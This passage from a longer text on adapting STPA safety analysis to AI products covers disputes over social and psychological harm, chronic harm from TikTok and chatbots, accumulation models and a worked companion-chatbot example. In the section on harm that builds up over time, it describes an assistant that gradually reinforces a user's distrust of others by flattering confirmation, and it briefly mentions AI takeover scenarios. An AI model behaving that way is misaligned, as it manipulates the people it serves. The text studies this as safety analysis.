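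This affects the analysis as well as the drawing. If the alarm is feedback, a false alarm appears in step 4 as one possible reason for a doctor's mistake, whereas if it is a command, the team analyzes it in step 3. Rismani and colleagues list four unsafe versions: no alarm when the risk is high, a false alarm, a late alarm, and so many alarms that doctors stop responding. A team that treated each alarm only as information could easily overlook the last one.

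Responsibility also differs between the two diagrams. A hospital that makes the alarm binding can't leave the doctor responsible for catching errors, because the doctor is no longer free to override the alarm.

Hospitals will often fall between the two versions. The alarm may be optional under the rules while senior staff question every doctor who ignores one. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that STPA's commands and feedback describe this kind of social influence poorly. A team could draw both diagrams and compare the results, which takes more time but avoids having to decide how free doctors are to ignore the alarm.

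### Abilities that outgrow the safeguards

Rismani and colleagues treat a mismatch between a changed model and its old safeguards as a separate type of loss scenario. Either retraining or a new group of users can cause this mismatch. In a similar storyboarding scenario, the team responsible for safety has no time to set new filter thresholds, so the product goes out with thresholds that may have been chosen for a different purpose.

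The change can come from the model itself. Suppose an early version of the image tool can't draw legible writing, so its filters check only for adult content. An update fixes the writing, and users discover that they can forge convincing doctor's notes and bank letters, even though the filters work as before and nobody decided to release a tool for forgery.

Companies also add features to ordinary software without reviewing the safeguards, so Rismani and colleagues slightly overstate the difference when they call this class of scenario unique to AI. But the developers of a learned model may find out what it can do only after users have tried it, whereas programmers who add a text tool to a drawing program know that they have added it.

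### How much STPA had to change

Rismani and colleagues have changed their account of how much STPA needs adapting for AI. The 2024 version of their paper found that the method readily applies to AI "albeit with a few adaptations", while the current version says that targeted adaptations are required. It describes the changes to step 1 as substantive and says step 3 needed minimal modification, but its conclusion still says that STPA's concepts and steps apply readily.

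These statements are compatible if the procedure stays the same and the judgements get harder. But the case studies don't establish whether the adaptations are necessary. The supplement reports that the analysts in the storyboarding case used the original STPA process, without changing it to find social and ethical risks. They still found many, including some that the researchers believe nobody had identified before, such as the effect that filters on English words could have on how the language changes. Leveson and Thomas had already let stakeholders decide which losses matter. The main argument for PHASE is therefore that it prompts analysts to use a freedom they already had, and explains how in terms that machine-learning teams understand.

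Rismani and colleagues state several other limits:

- The analysts' own values affect the results. They can leave social factors out of a diagram as easily as they can put them in. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.
- Three case studies can't represent all AI products, and none of the three involves an agent that operates other software by itself.
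- The analysis takes time and expertise, even with the templates and worked example that they provide.

### The dispute over social harm

PHASE lists the loss of diversity alongside the loss of life. Some safety researchers think this is too much to expect of safety engineering.

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower extension. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment, and the paper proposes adding psychological harm, defined as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They deliberately set the threshold low, so that frustration and sadness count as well as mental illness. An annoying chatbot can still be safe, because engineers call a system safe when its risk of harm is acceptable, and a small risk of brief frustration usually would be.

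They would leave out systemic harm, meaning damage that extends beyond individuals to communities or social structures, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. Their main reason is that safety engineers have to estimate a risk before deciding whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so testing a model's outputs won't reveal them. Psychologists, by contrast, have questionnaires that measure distress. The law has also begun to recognise psychological harm, and Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

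Their other reason is that the field would lose its focus. They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the workplace regulator OSHA being put in charge of discrimination and of retraining people who lose their jobs. OSHA's inspectors know about hazards like benzene but would lack the expertise for these tasks. Fearnley and colleagues still think systemic harms matter, but they assign them to the wider field of AI ethics, which they see as including safety.

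The practical argument leads to an odd dividing line. One of their examples of psychological harm is Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. Testing Dora's answers would not reveal this, because it depends on how the health service divides up the work. But some kinds of discrimination are easy to test for. For example, a hospital can count how often its alarm misses sepsis in babies from each ethnic group.

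Dobbe (2022) argues for including social harms in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. His first example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. If officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there. Those arrests go into the data for the next version, which sends still more officers to the same streets. Because the bias comes from this loop between the software and the police, developers cannot remove it by correcting the software alone, even if they adjust it until its outputs pass a mathematical test of fairness. Dobbe would extend the system boundary to include where the data come from and how the police use the predictions.

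Dobbe's other example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection agency found that officials had used an automated system to classify families by risk. Many families ran up large debts and had to sell their homes, and some people took their own lives. Dobbe argues that the authorities' model of what they were controlling should have included what a false accusation does to a family. They could then have set constraints, such as requiring a proper way for families to contest the decision. This case is the strongest evidence against leaving out systemic harm, because an ordinary safeguard might have prevented much of the damage.

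The PHASE guideline partly addresses the worry that some losses can't be measured. Its running example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One of the losses is the loss of justice, which nobody can measure in a courtroom, but the analysts link it to the hazard that the judge misunderstands the prediction. A court could test for that hazard by asking judges what a given score means.

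### What happens as "safety" grows

Fearnley and Habli, who also co-wrote *Risk of What?*, study this dispute in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to widen over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, but it now also covers adults, the internet, and milder acts that may be neither repeated nor intended. Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" in AI has likewise widened to include new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as low mood. By this account, the low threshold for distress in *Risk of What?* is an example of concept creep.

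Fearnley and Habli explicitly decline to say whether the change is progress, although its name sounds like a complaint. They report that after an international summit on AI safety in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The best argument for his view is that a word covering everything gives a team no guidance on what to test or which of two goals to sacrifice. Such a broad meaning also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as an advance in safety, a practice called "safetywashing".

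Fearnley and Habli also see benefits in a wider concept of safety. It encourages teams to consider how different harms affect one another, and it could improve safety cases, the structured arguments that companies write to show that a system is acceptably safe. If "safe" could mean several things, a company has to specify which harms it has considered, how it reduced them and for whom.

### One product under each definition

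The entries below apply the definitions to the hospital's prescribing assistant from earlier sections to show where they differ. None of these works discusses such a product. The baseline is the definition Fearnley and Habli use for traditional safety engineering, which already includes severe psychological injury.

| Possible loss | Traditional baseline | Fearnley and colleagues | Dobbe; Rismani and colleagues |
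|---|---|---|---|
| A patient dies of a tenfold overdose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors burn out because the assistant leaves them only the hard cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A blunt message upsets a patient for an evening | No | Yes, but the risk may be acceptable | Yes, if stakeholders value it |
| Doctors lose the ability to calculate doses | Only as a cause of overdoses | Unclear | Yes, if stakeholders value it |
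| Patients from one ethnic group get more wrong doses than others | The injuries, but not the inequality | The injuries and distress, but not the inequality | Yes |
| The public trusts doctors less | No | No | Yes, if stakeholders value it |

It is unclear whether losing a skill counts as psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues name "cognitive atrophy" among the psychological harms that researchers should study, but they define psychological harm as suffering or distress, and a doctor who has forgotten how to calculate a dose may feel neither.

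Listing unequal treatment as a loss can change a hospital's decision even when the hospital already counts injuries. Suppose the assistant gets 1 per cent of doses wrong for 900 patients and 10 per cent wrong for the other 100, who belong to one ethnic group. That makes 9 errors in the larger group and 10 in the smaller, or 1.9 per cent overall. A hospital that accepts an error rate of up to 2 per cent would approve the assistant. If it had also listed unequal treatment as a loss, it would compare the groups and find that one faces ten times the risk of the other.

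A team doing STPA can list losses without first agreeing on what "safety" means. For each loss, it can ask whether the designers can influence it and whether anyone could tell if a constraint was working. Unequal dosing easily meets both criteria. Doctors' loss of skill also meets them, since the hospital can test its doctors, although the hazard is hard to state when no single day's use is dangerous. Loss of public trust in doctors probably doesn't, because the hospital couldn't separate the assistant's effect from the many other influences on trust. Loss of trust among the hospital's own patients is more workable, because the hospital can survey them before and after it introduces the assistant.

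## Why standard STPA misses harm that builds up slowly

A hospital using STPA can list its doctors' loss of skill in step 1, but the hazard that leads to that loss is hard to state, and the later steps are harder still.

Tran (2025) ran into these difficulties while using STPA on an almost purely chronic harm. Tran's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, is about people who open the short-video app TikTok without really deciding to. "Unreflective habit formation" means that a habit develops without the person noticing or agreeing to it. In April 2025, Tran interviewed 12 female university students in Hue, Vietnam. Most of them used the app to relieve boredom and thought well of it.

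Tran lists three losses. Users lose time, lose the ability to concentrate, and develop rigid identities, meaning that they settle into a narrow set of tastes and values after repeatedly seeing the same kind of content. Many of the students, for example, copied the "cute" gestures they saw in videos. The interviews didn't measure anyone's concentration, and Tran acknowledges taking the losses from earlier literature without testing them. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that TikTok causes these harms, but it shows in detail what happens when an analyst applies STPA to them.

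### Losses with no date and hazards with no threshold

*UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides on STAMP, defines an accident as an "undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss". Analysts can work back from the moment an event happened. For example, engineers know roughly when the Mars lander's engines stopped, so they can ask what its software had stored just before that. When a student gradually loses the ability to concentrate on a long book, nobody can identify the day it happened, so analysts have no such moment to work back from.

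When no single moment marks the accident, it is hard to say which state of the system is the hazard. Tran describes the problem as a series of sessions. One or two do no harm. Losses begin at the *n*th session, perhaps too faintly for anyone to notice, and by a later *y*th session they are too severe to undo easily. Nobody knows what *n* or *y* is. If experts could agree on a threshold, analysts could treat crossing it as a "pseudo-accident" and describe the state of the system at that point. Tran leaves the threshold to specialists and warns that, until they agree, each analyst will have to pick one, and different choices will lead to different analyses.

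Tran attributes the difficulty to STAMP's origins in physical engineering, but that is only part of the explanation. Carbon monoxide also builds up gradually, yet the boiler hazard was easy to state because a detector can measure the gas and doctors know roughly how much of it makes people ill. TikTok's users can look up their screen time, but they have no comparable way to measure their ability to concentrate.

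A threshold also doesn't have to mark a natural tipping point. For example, regulators chose OSHA's long-term limit for benzene, which isn't the concentration at which leukaemia begins. Someone could choose a limit for an app the same way, but would need at least a rough idea of how harm increases with use.

### Every action passes

In step 3, analysts consider one command at a time. For example, if the hospital's assistant tells a doctor the correct dose for a patient, the team checks that answer against the four types of unsafe control action.

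| Type | Check on this one answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Did the doctor need a dose and not get one? | No |
| Provided | Is the dose dangerous for this patient? | No |
| Wrong time | Did the answer come too late, or before the test results it depends on? | No |
| Wrong duration | Did the answer stop too soon or go on too long? | Not applicable, because an answer has no duration |

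If the doctor asks for 20 dose calculations a day on 220 days a year, the system will give 8,800 answers over two years. The team could approve all of them, and the doctor might still be unable to calculate a dose alone after those two years.

Reviewing an assistant's replies one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many conversations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read it separately would have no reason to object. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps confirming the same account and adapts to the explanations the person accepts, which makes other explanations harder to consider.

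### Feedback that comes late or looks like success

TikTok's developers judge the app by engagement metrics, such as the number of active users and the length of their sessions. A student who opens the app compulsively and stays for an hour improves both metrics. The developers therefore get prompt feedback on the behaviour that Tran links to the losses, but the feedback looks like success to them. Tran inferred this from published sources, including TikTok's job advertisements, and didn't interview anyone at the company, so some details may be wrong.

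Users are unlikely to report this kind of harm. Only one of the 12 students said she was close to addiction, and she explained it by saying that people around her behaved the same way. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) suggest a deeper reason. They argue, on philosophical grounds and not from measurements, that emotions direct what people notice, so if a system gradually changes someone's emotional responses, that person may not notice what they have stopped caring about. If so, a satisfaction survey would miss the harm. They also point out that the harm may fall on a user's friends or family, who may never have used the system and would have little reason to contact its developers.

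In the hospital, the first clear sign might come during a computer failure, when doctors have to calculate doses themselves and can't. By then they may have been out of practice for two years.

Leveson and Thomas include late and missing feedback among the causes that analysts should look for in step 4. But analysts find those causes by working backwards from an unsafe control action, so they have no starting point if they identified no unsafe control actions in step 3.

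### When users' choices are part of the loop

Unlike the blood sugar that an insulin pump acts on, TikTok's users make choices about what to watch. Tran's control structure treats them as controllers because they tap, scroll and change settings. It also treats their habits and attention as the processes that the app's other controllers try to influence.

The two processes reinforce each other. A student opens the app out of habit, meaning to stay a few minutes, and becomes absorbed. The longer she stays, the more data the app collects about what holds her attention. It uses the data to improve its recommendations, which makes her next visit more rewarding and strengthens the habit.

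Li and colleagues draw on a theory from media research called "reinforcing spirals". People choose content that suits their interests, the content changes those interests, and the changed interests influence what they choose next. The process doesn't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken it. But the theory implies that a person's next request to an AI assistant may partly result from its earlier answers.

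This undermines the way analysts use context in step 3, where they judge a command against a fact about the world, such as "when the patient's blood sugar is falling." If the context is "when the user asks for more reassurance," the assistant may have helped to create that wish. An analyst who takes the request as evidence of what is good for the user will probably judge the reassurance to be safe.

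Li and colleagues think the loop could be tighter with a chat assistant than with a social media feed. A feed mainly chooses among existing posts, while an assistant can write a new answer to the objection a user has just made. Users also tell it what worries them, it may remember this in later sessions, and the same assistant may advise them on work, shopping and relationships. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and haven't compared the size of the effects. They also stress that repeated use can do good, for example by helping people learn, so an analyst can't count repetition alone as harm.

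### Analysing the habit in place of the losses

No threshold was available, so Tran stopped trying to derive a hazard from the losses and analysed how the habit forms. Tran treated it as a small accident each time someone opened TikTok without thinking because they were bored, tired, stressed or had time to spare. The safety constraint was that the system must not encourage this. It is much easier to observe people opening an app than a decline in their concentration.

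With a hazard in place, Tran could continue the analysis and found 17 unsafe control actions. These are four of them:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| App | It sends notifications when people aren't using it. | It must avoid non-essential notifications at those times. |
| App | It lets users bypass the screen-time alarms they have set. | It must not let them bypass the alarms. |
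| Recommendation algorithms | They favour short videos over longer ones. | They must not favour short videos. |
| Development team | It relies on engagement metrics to shape the app. | It must not rely on these metrics alone. |

Changing the hazard creates two problems. Leveson and Thomas want a hazard to be a state that nobody ever wants, but Tran's hazard can include normal use, such as a student opening TikTok to unwind after an exam, which may be exactly what she wants. It also gives the first visit the same weight as the thousandth, although the losses are supposed to come from repetition. If TikTok halved its notifications, an analyst using Tran's results would know that the hazard should occur less often, but not whether it occurred rarely enough to protect anyone's concentration. Tran says that the change doesn't compromise the validity of the results, which seems fair for the list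 of risky features but less so for any claim about how much use is safe.

Tran found no unsafe control actions of the "wrong time" type. Timing could still matter to chronic harm because, as Li and colleagues point out, the same actions can have different consequences in a different order. A junior doctor who learns to calculate doses by hand before using an assistant may keep a skill that a colleague who starts with the assistant never acquires. But analysts use the "wrong time" type to examine when a controller gives a single command, so they would easily overlook the order of actions over years.

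In step 4, Tran considered four categories of cause and found only one, unsafe behaviour by a controller, very useful. The other three concern feedback, the path that commands take, and the controlled process. Tran associates these mainly with faulty physical parts, such as sensors, whereas TikTok's features work as intended and were chosen by its developers because they increase engagement. Engineers are also likely to find and fix real faults quickly.

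Tran may have set the feedback category aside too quickly, since feedback can be missing even when nothing has broken. For example, the developers have no measure of users' well-being, and Tran recommends that the Vietnamese government look into requiring one.

The control structure was more helpful. Tran traced 15 unsafe control actions involving the app and its algorithms to the two by the development team. The team answers to managers who care about engagement because TikTok earns its money from advertising and online shopping. Tran concludes that the company is unlikely to change this by itself and that the main responsibility falls on the government, whose rules mostly deal with harmful content and don't explicitly cover habits. An analyst who studied only the recommendation algorithms would probably have missed the role of the managers and the government. The loss scenarios also led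 to specific recommendations, such as making screen-time settings easier to find and harder to bypass.

### Misinformation on Instagram

Another Delft thesis, *Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram* (Zanon Brenck, 2025), includes repetition in a different way. Roel Dobbe, who argued for including social harms in safety engineering, supervised both theses, so they aren't fully independent tests of the method.

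Zanon Brenck first drew diagrams of cause and effect and identified six self-reinforcing loops in them. In one, a person believes a false claim about mental health, acts on it, becomes distressed, and is then more likely to believe the next false claim. In another, people engage with misleading posts, so Instagram's algorithm recommends more of them. She then defined a single loss for the STPA, a decline in users' mental well-being "due to repeated exposure" to misleading or distressing content.

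Zanon Brenck took three hazards from the six loops. One is that the algorithm favours engaging content whether or not it is accurate, which increases exposure to harmful misinformation. This is closer to a chronic hazard than Tran's because it concerns something that accumulates, but it doesn't specify how much exposure is too much. One of the loops explicitly describes long-term decline, in which worsening mental health leads people to consume even more misinformation, but she didn't use it for any of the three hazards.

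The later parts of the analysis return to individual posts. One constraint requires the moderation system to detect and suppress harmful misinformation within a set time. In one loss scenario, a misleading post gets past the filters because its author used emojis and euphemisms. Analyzing individual posts works better for misinformation than it would for Tran's subject, because a single post about curing anxiety can be false, while there is nothing wrong with any one dance video.

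Zanon Brenck also interviewed ten Brazilians aged 20 to 33 about what they valued in mental health content. She grouped their answers under knowledge, autonomy, safety and integrity, and used these values to refine the STPA and choose four recommendations, including a way to break up echo chambers and a filter that users control. The interviews revealed conflicts that the diagrams alone might not have shown, such as some participants wanting accurate information but also seeking quick, simple advice. Interviews like these can help a team decide which losses matter and which remedies people would accept, but they don't show how many misleading posts a person can see before being harmed.

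### Accumulative risk and trajectory neglect

Other researchers have described the same gap without using STPA. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) considers how AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity couldn't recover. People usually picture such a catastrophe as "decisive", a single abrupt event such as a superintelligent system taking over. Kasirzadeh argues that the catastrophe could also be "accumulative", with smaller disruptions weakening society until a triggering event causes a collapse. In her imagined scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment make one another worse.

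Kasirzadeh's comparison with greenhouse gases fits chronic harm well, since the damage comes from the total of many minor emissions. A weakened society that collapses after a modest shock is more like the corroded tank, and in that case a team could also strengthen the structure or guard against the trigger. Kasirzadeh faces Tran's problem on a much larger scale. She suggests using risk assessment, historical precedent, expert opinion and monitoring to set critical thresholds, but leaves the values to other work.

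Li and colleagues apply the idea of accumulative risk to the everyday use of AI. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for the habit of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents get the attention. They give three reasons why such harms are hard to see:

- **Visibility.** Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and inspect it. A gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves no such record.
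- **Attribution.** If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the person may be using it because they were already isolated.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and an average can hide a group of people who are harmed.

The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us* warns against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. An analyst would make the same mistake by treating an empty table of unsafe control actions as evidence that years of use are safe. The paper doesn't measure how much safety work neglects harms that build up slowly.

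### Single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harm

Ifländer and colleagues divide the harms that AI systems do through people's emotions into three time scales.

| Time scale | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | The system gives one wrongful response. | A chatbot responds badly to someone in a crisis. |
| Multi-turn | The person has prolonged exposure, and no single output need be wrong. | A user becomes over-dependent on a chatbot. |
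| Long-term | Extended use changes the person's views, emotional judgement or expectations of others without their noticing. | A user gets used to a chatbot that never causes friction and finds human relationships harder. |

They think that content moderation and tests of single responses mostly cover single-turn harm but aren't designed to detect the other two kinds. They cite a precedent for multi-turn harm in which a teenager died by suicide after a recommendation system showed the teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content.

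Single-turn harm is acute, but the other two kinds are difficult to separate. Ifländer and colleagues put them in the same column when they list the harms from each type of system. The number of turns is also a poor measure of exposure, because a person can exchange 50 messages with a chatbot in one night or over a year. Any resulting harm is probably acute in the first case and chronic in the second, so an analyst can't classify it by counting turns.

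### Whether STPA already covers chronic harm

A defender of STPA could reply that the method needs no change. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders list any loss they find unacceptable, and one type of unsafe control action already covers commands that last too long.

STPA lets analysts choose which losses to consider, and both Delft theses used this freedom to include a chronic loss without difficulty. The difficulties came later, in stating a hazard and connecting individual actions to it.

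The "too long" type is less useful than it sounds because it applies to one continuous command. Tran used it to include TikTok sessions that went on too long, but limiting each session doesn't limit the total. Suppose the app ended every session after an hour. Someone who opened it 12 times a day for 15 minutes would never reach the limit but would watch for three hours a day, or about 1,100 hours a year. Someone who wanted to watch only on Sundays, for 90 minutes, would be cut off every week, even though that would total just 78 hours a year. Benzene has two exposure limits because limiting each exposure doesn't limit the total.

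STPA can catch some loss of skill. Among the causes in step 4, Leveson and Thomas include a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time, and a doctor's control algorithm includes the ability to judge a dose. A team investigating why a doctor accepted a tenfold overdose could well find that the doctor was out of practice. But the team would find this chronic harm as a cause of an acute one, and in the case of Tran's students there is no acute harm, such as an overdose, to prompt the search.

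The best defence of standard STPA is that Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe control action to include previous actions. A team could write "The assistant supplies a dose when the doctor has not calculated one unaided in the past *X* weeks" as a valid entry of the "provided" type, so STPA's format can express a chronic harm. The team could even leave *X* blank at first, which suggests that Tran didn't have to wait for an agreed threshold before analysing the losses.

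But a team that follows the four steps is unlikely to write that entry unless someone already has the loss of skill in mind, because nothing in the steps prompts the team to consider the combined effect of individually harmless actions. The blank is also harder to fill than the ones in Leveson and Thomas's examples. Those examples leave open how many seconds after touchdown an aircraft's automatic brakes may take to engage, which engineers can work out from the runway length and the aircraft's speed. To find *X* for the doctors, someone would have to test their unaided skill repeatedly over months.

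## Writing accumulated exposure into the analysis

When no single use of a product is dangerous, a team can still state a hazard in terms of accumulated exposure. For example, "the doctor's accumulated reliance on the assistant is above the limit" can be a hazard, just as carbon monoxide above a certain concentration can. The doctor's use of the assistant can't be a hazard by itself, because the hospital bought the assistant for doctors to use. To calculate accumulated exposure, the team has to know how quickly it builds up and how quickly people recover from it.

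### A simple model of accumulation

The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A person's level $L$ at the end of a day is 0.9 times the previous day's level plus that day's exposure $x$:

$$L_t = 0.9\,L_{t-1} + x_t$$

The level starts at zero. The factor 0.9 represents recovery, so without new exposure the level falls by a tenth each day and halves in about a week. The designers limit each event to 3 units of exposure, and specialists have agreed that a level above 8 is hazardous.

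Suppose one person has a single event of one unit every day, and another has a single event of 0.7 units every day.

| Day | Level at 1 unit a day | Level at 0.7 units a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 6.7 |

At one unit a day, the level passes 8 on day 16, although each event is only a third of the permitted size. With steady exposure, the level approaches ten times the daily amount, so in this model a person can have up to 0.8 units a day indefinitely without the level passing 8. At 0.7 units a day, for example, the level climbs towards 7.

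A third person has 3 units every Sunday and nothing on other days. Each event is right at the limit, but their level peaks just below 5.8.

The model also shows how an identical action can become unsafe. To keep the level at or below 8, the exposure on any day can't exceed

$$8 - 0.9\,L_{t-1}$$

On day 16, the person who has had one unit a day can safely have only about 0.85 units. A team could write the unsafe control action as "The system provides one unit of exposure when the previous day's level was above 7.8." The first action to fail this check is the one on day 16.

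### Haber's rule

Toxicologists have long used a simpler calculation. Under Haber's rule, the concentration $C$ of a poison multiplied by the exposure time $t$ is constant for a given effect:

$$C \times t = k$$

*Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide*, a study of honeybees, explains Haber's rule, under which halving the concentration of a poison doubles the time it takes to have the same effect. The German chemist Fritz Haber based the rule on experiments in which he gassed animals.

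Only the total counts under this rule, because nobody recovers. The accumulation model gives the same result if the factor 0.9 becomes 1. Other values give very different answers:

| Share of the level that remains each day | 1 unit a day passes 8 on | 0.7 units a day passes 8 on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never | Never |
| 0.9 | Day 16 | Never |
| 0.95 | Day 10 | Day 17 |
| 1 (Haber's rule) | Day 9 | Day 12 |

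Haber's rule therefore overstates the danger of low exposures if the body can repair the damage or clear the poison. *Reduced Life Expectancy Model for Effects of Long Term Exposure*, a paper on poisons in fish, credits a researcher named Warren with recognising the importance of exposure time first. Warren's formula subtracts a threshold from the concentration:

$$(C - C_0) \times t = k$$

Below the threshold $C_0$, no length of exposure produces the effect. *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves* gives a more general version, in which the difference $C - C_0$ is raised to a power. The accumulation model also has a threshold, 0.8 units a day, but this one results from recovery.

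The rule can also understate the danger. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids*, which is about a class of insecticides, gives time an exponent:

$$C \times t^n = k$$

Haber's rule is the case where $n = 1$. For several cancer-causing chemicals, Druckrey and colleagues found an exponent of about 2, and higher in some experiments. With $n = 2$, halving the concentration makes the effect take only 1.4 times as long, so the weaker exposure does the same damage with about 30 per cent less of the chemical in total. Some poisons have an exponent well below 1, which the insecticide paper attributes to slow but reversible binding in the body. With $n = 0.5$, halving the concentration makes the effect take four times as long.

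Even for environmental chemicals, information on long-term effects is scarce, according to the fish paper, because most studies of exposure time have been fairly short.

The effects of conversations with an AI system probably don't add up as neatly as those of chemical doses. Li and colleagues argue that accumulation involves more than the number of small failures. Hearing an answer repeatedly can make it seem more credible, and a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the assistant. Details that a user shared for separate tasks can reveal more when combined. An hour of conversation in the sixth month may therefore have a larger effect than an hour in the first week, which an exponent above 1 would represent. A later reply can also correct an earlier mistake, which neither formula allows for.

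### What HbA1c adds to the insulin pump

The earlier insulin pump analysis covered only low blood sugar. High blood sugar mostly causes chronic harm, such as damage to the small blood vessels in the eyes and kidneys.

Doctors can measure this exposure with a blood test called HbA1c. Glucose attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and more attaches when blood sugar is higher. The test gives the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached. Red blood cells live for about four months, so the result reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, with recent weeks counting most. The accumulation model works similarly, with recovery corresponding to new cells replacing old ones.

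With this test available, the team can state the chronic hazard as a level:

> H-2 (added): The patient's HbA1c is above the limit their doctor has set [L-1].

The strongest evidence that this level matters comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, reported in *The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993). Researchers randomly assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to intensive treatment (an insulin pump or at least three injections a day) or conventional treatment (one or two injections a day). About half of the patients had no eye disease at the start, and the rest had a mild form. The researchers followed them all for an average of 6.5 years.

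Average HbA1c, a measure of chronic exposure to glucose, was about 7 per cent with intensive treatment and 9 per cent with conventional treatment. Intensive treatment reduced the risk of developing eye disease by 76 per cent among patients who had none at the start, and the risk of it getting worse by 54 per cent among those who already had it. According to *Practical steps to improving the management of type 1 diabetes*, the difference in HbA1c accounts for more than 90 per cent of the benefit.

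*What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about diabetic retinopathy* reports that, in two trials, about 6 per cent of patients on strict glucose control developed damage to small blood vessels, compared with 23 per cent on conventional treatment.

But patients on intensive treatment in the 1993 trial also had severe low blood sugar two to three times as often. More insulin lowered their average blood sugar, which made it easier for it to fall too low. A team that listed only H-2 could approve a pump that protected patients' eyes but caused more of them to lose consciousness.

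The average doesn't show whether blood sugar fell too low. Suppose one patient's blood sugar stays at 8 mmol/L all day, while another's is 9 for 20 hours and 3 for four hours. Both average 8, but only the second falls below the limit of 4 used in the earlier example. The pump's hazard analysis therefore needs one hazard for the average and another for the level at any moment, just as benzene needs two exposure limits. The doctor then has to consider the patient's risk of low blood sugar when setting the HbA1c limit.

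HbA1c also misses earlier exposure that still affects the disease. Researchers kept following the patients after the trial ended. By the eleventh year of follow-up, average HbA1c in the two groups differed by only 0.1 percentage points, but those who had received intensive treatment during the trial had 57 per cent fewer non-fatal heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease, according to *Vascular memory*. A team choosing a measure of exposure should therefore check that it covers the whole period of exposure that contributes to the harm.

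### A companion chatbot in four steps

People use companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. In this invented example, a man who has just moved to a new city talks to one every evening.

AI researchers have paid little attention to the chronic harms such products could cause. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for *Brainrot*, and found ten papers on threats to thinking and mental health and none on the loss of skills. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but it is unlikely to have missed hundreds.

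**Step 1.** The team lists a chronic loss and an acute one, and states a hazard for each.

> L-1: The user suffers a lasting loss of close relationships with other people.
>
> L-2: The user dies or is seriously injured.
>
> H-1: The user's accumulated exposure to the chatbot as a companion is above *X* [L-1].
>
> H-2: The user is in danger of suicide or self-harm and is not in contact with anyone who can help [L-2].

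The team could count each hour of personal conversation as one unit and ignore requests for recipes. This is easy to calculate from the operator's records, but it is a poorer measure than HbA1c because it describes the man's use of the product, not his condition. An hour a day may be harmless if he also sees friends every weekend. Li and colleagues cite research on teenagers in which more social media use was associated with better mood for some and worse mood for others. A single *X* for every user would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

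**Step 2.** The control structure includes the company that operates the chatbot.

| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chatbot | Commands: training rewards, instructions, time limits, whether to keep memories between conversations |
| Chatbot | User | Replies, notifications, invitations to return, suggestions to take a break |
| User | Chatbot | Messages, and decisions to start or end a conversation |
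| Chatbot | Operator | Feedback: length and number of conversations, user ratings |
| User | Operator | Missing feedback: how much contact the user has with other people |

The operator could fill the gap with a survey every 90 days, but the answers would arrive late. If the man has one unit a day and the accumulation model's numbers apply, his level passes the limit on day 16, and the operator learns how he is doing 74 days later. But the operator can calculate the man's exposure every night. It can use that figure to decide when to act, and use the survey to check whether *X* is set correctly.

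In step 3, the team checks each command against the usual four types of unsafe control action. It also asks two questions about the context: how often the chatbot has recently given the command (frequency) and how long a pattern has continued (persistence).

| Type | Question | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | Frequency | The chatbot invites the user to return when he has talked to it on each of the past *A* days [H-1]. | It must not invite him to return after *A* days of use in a row. |
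| Provided | Persistence | The chatbot offers only reassurance about a worry when it has already done so in *B* conversations [H-1]. | After *B* such conversations, it must offer something else, such as help with talking to a friend. |
| Not provided | Persistence | The chatbot does not suggest other company when the user's exposure has risen for *C* weeks [H-1]. | It must suggest other company after *C* weeks of rising exposure. |
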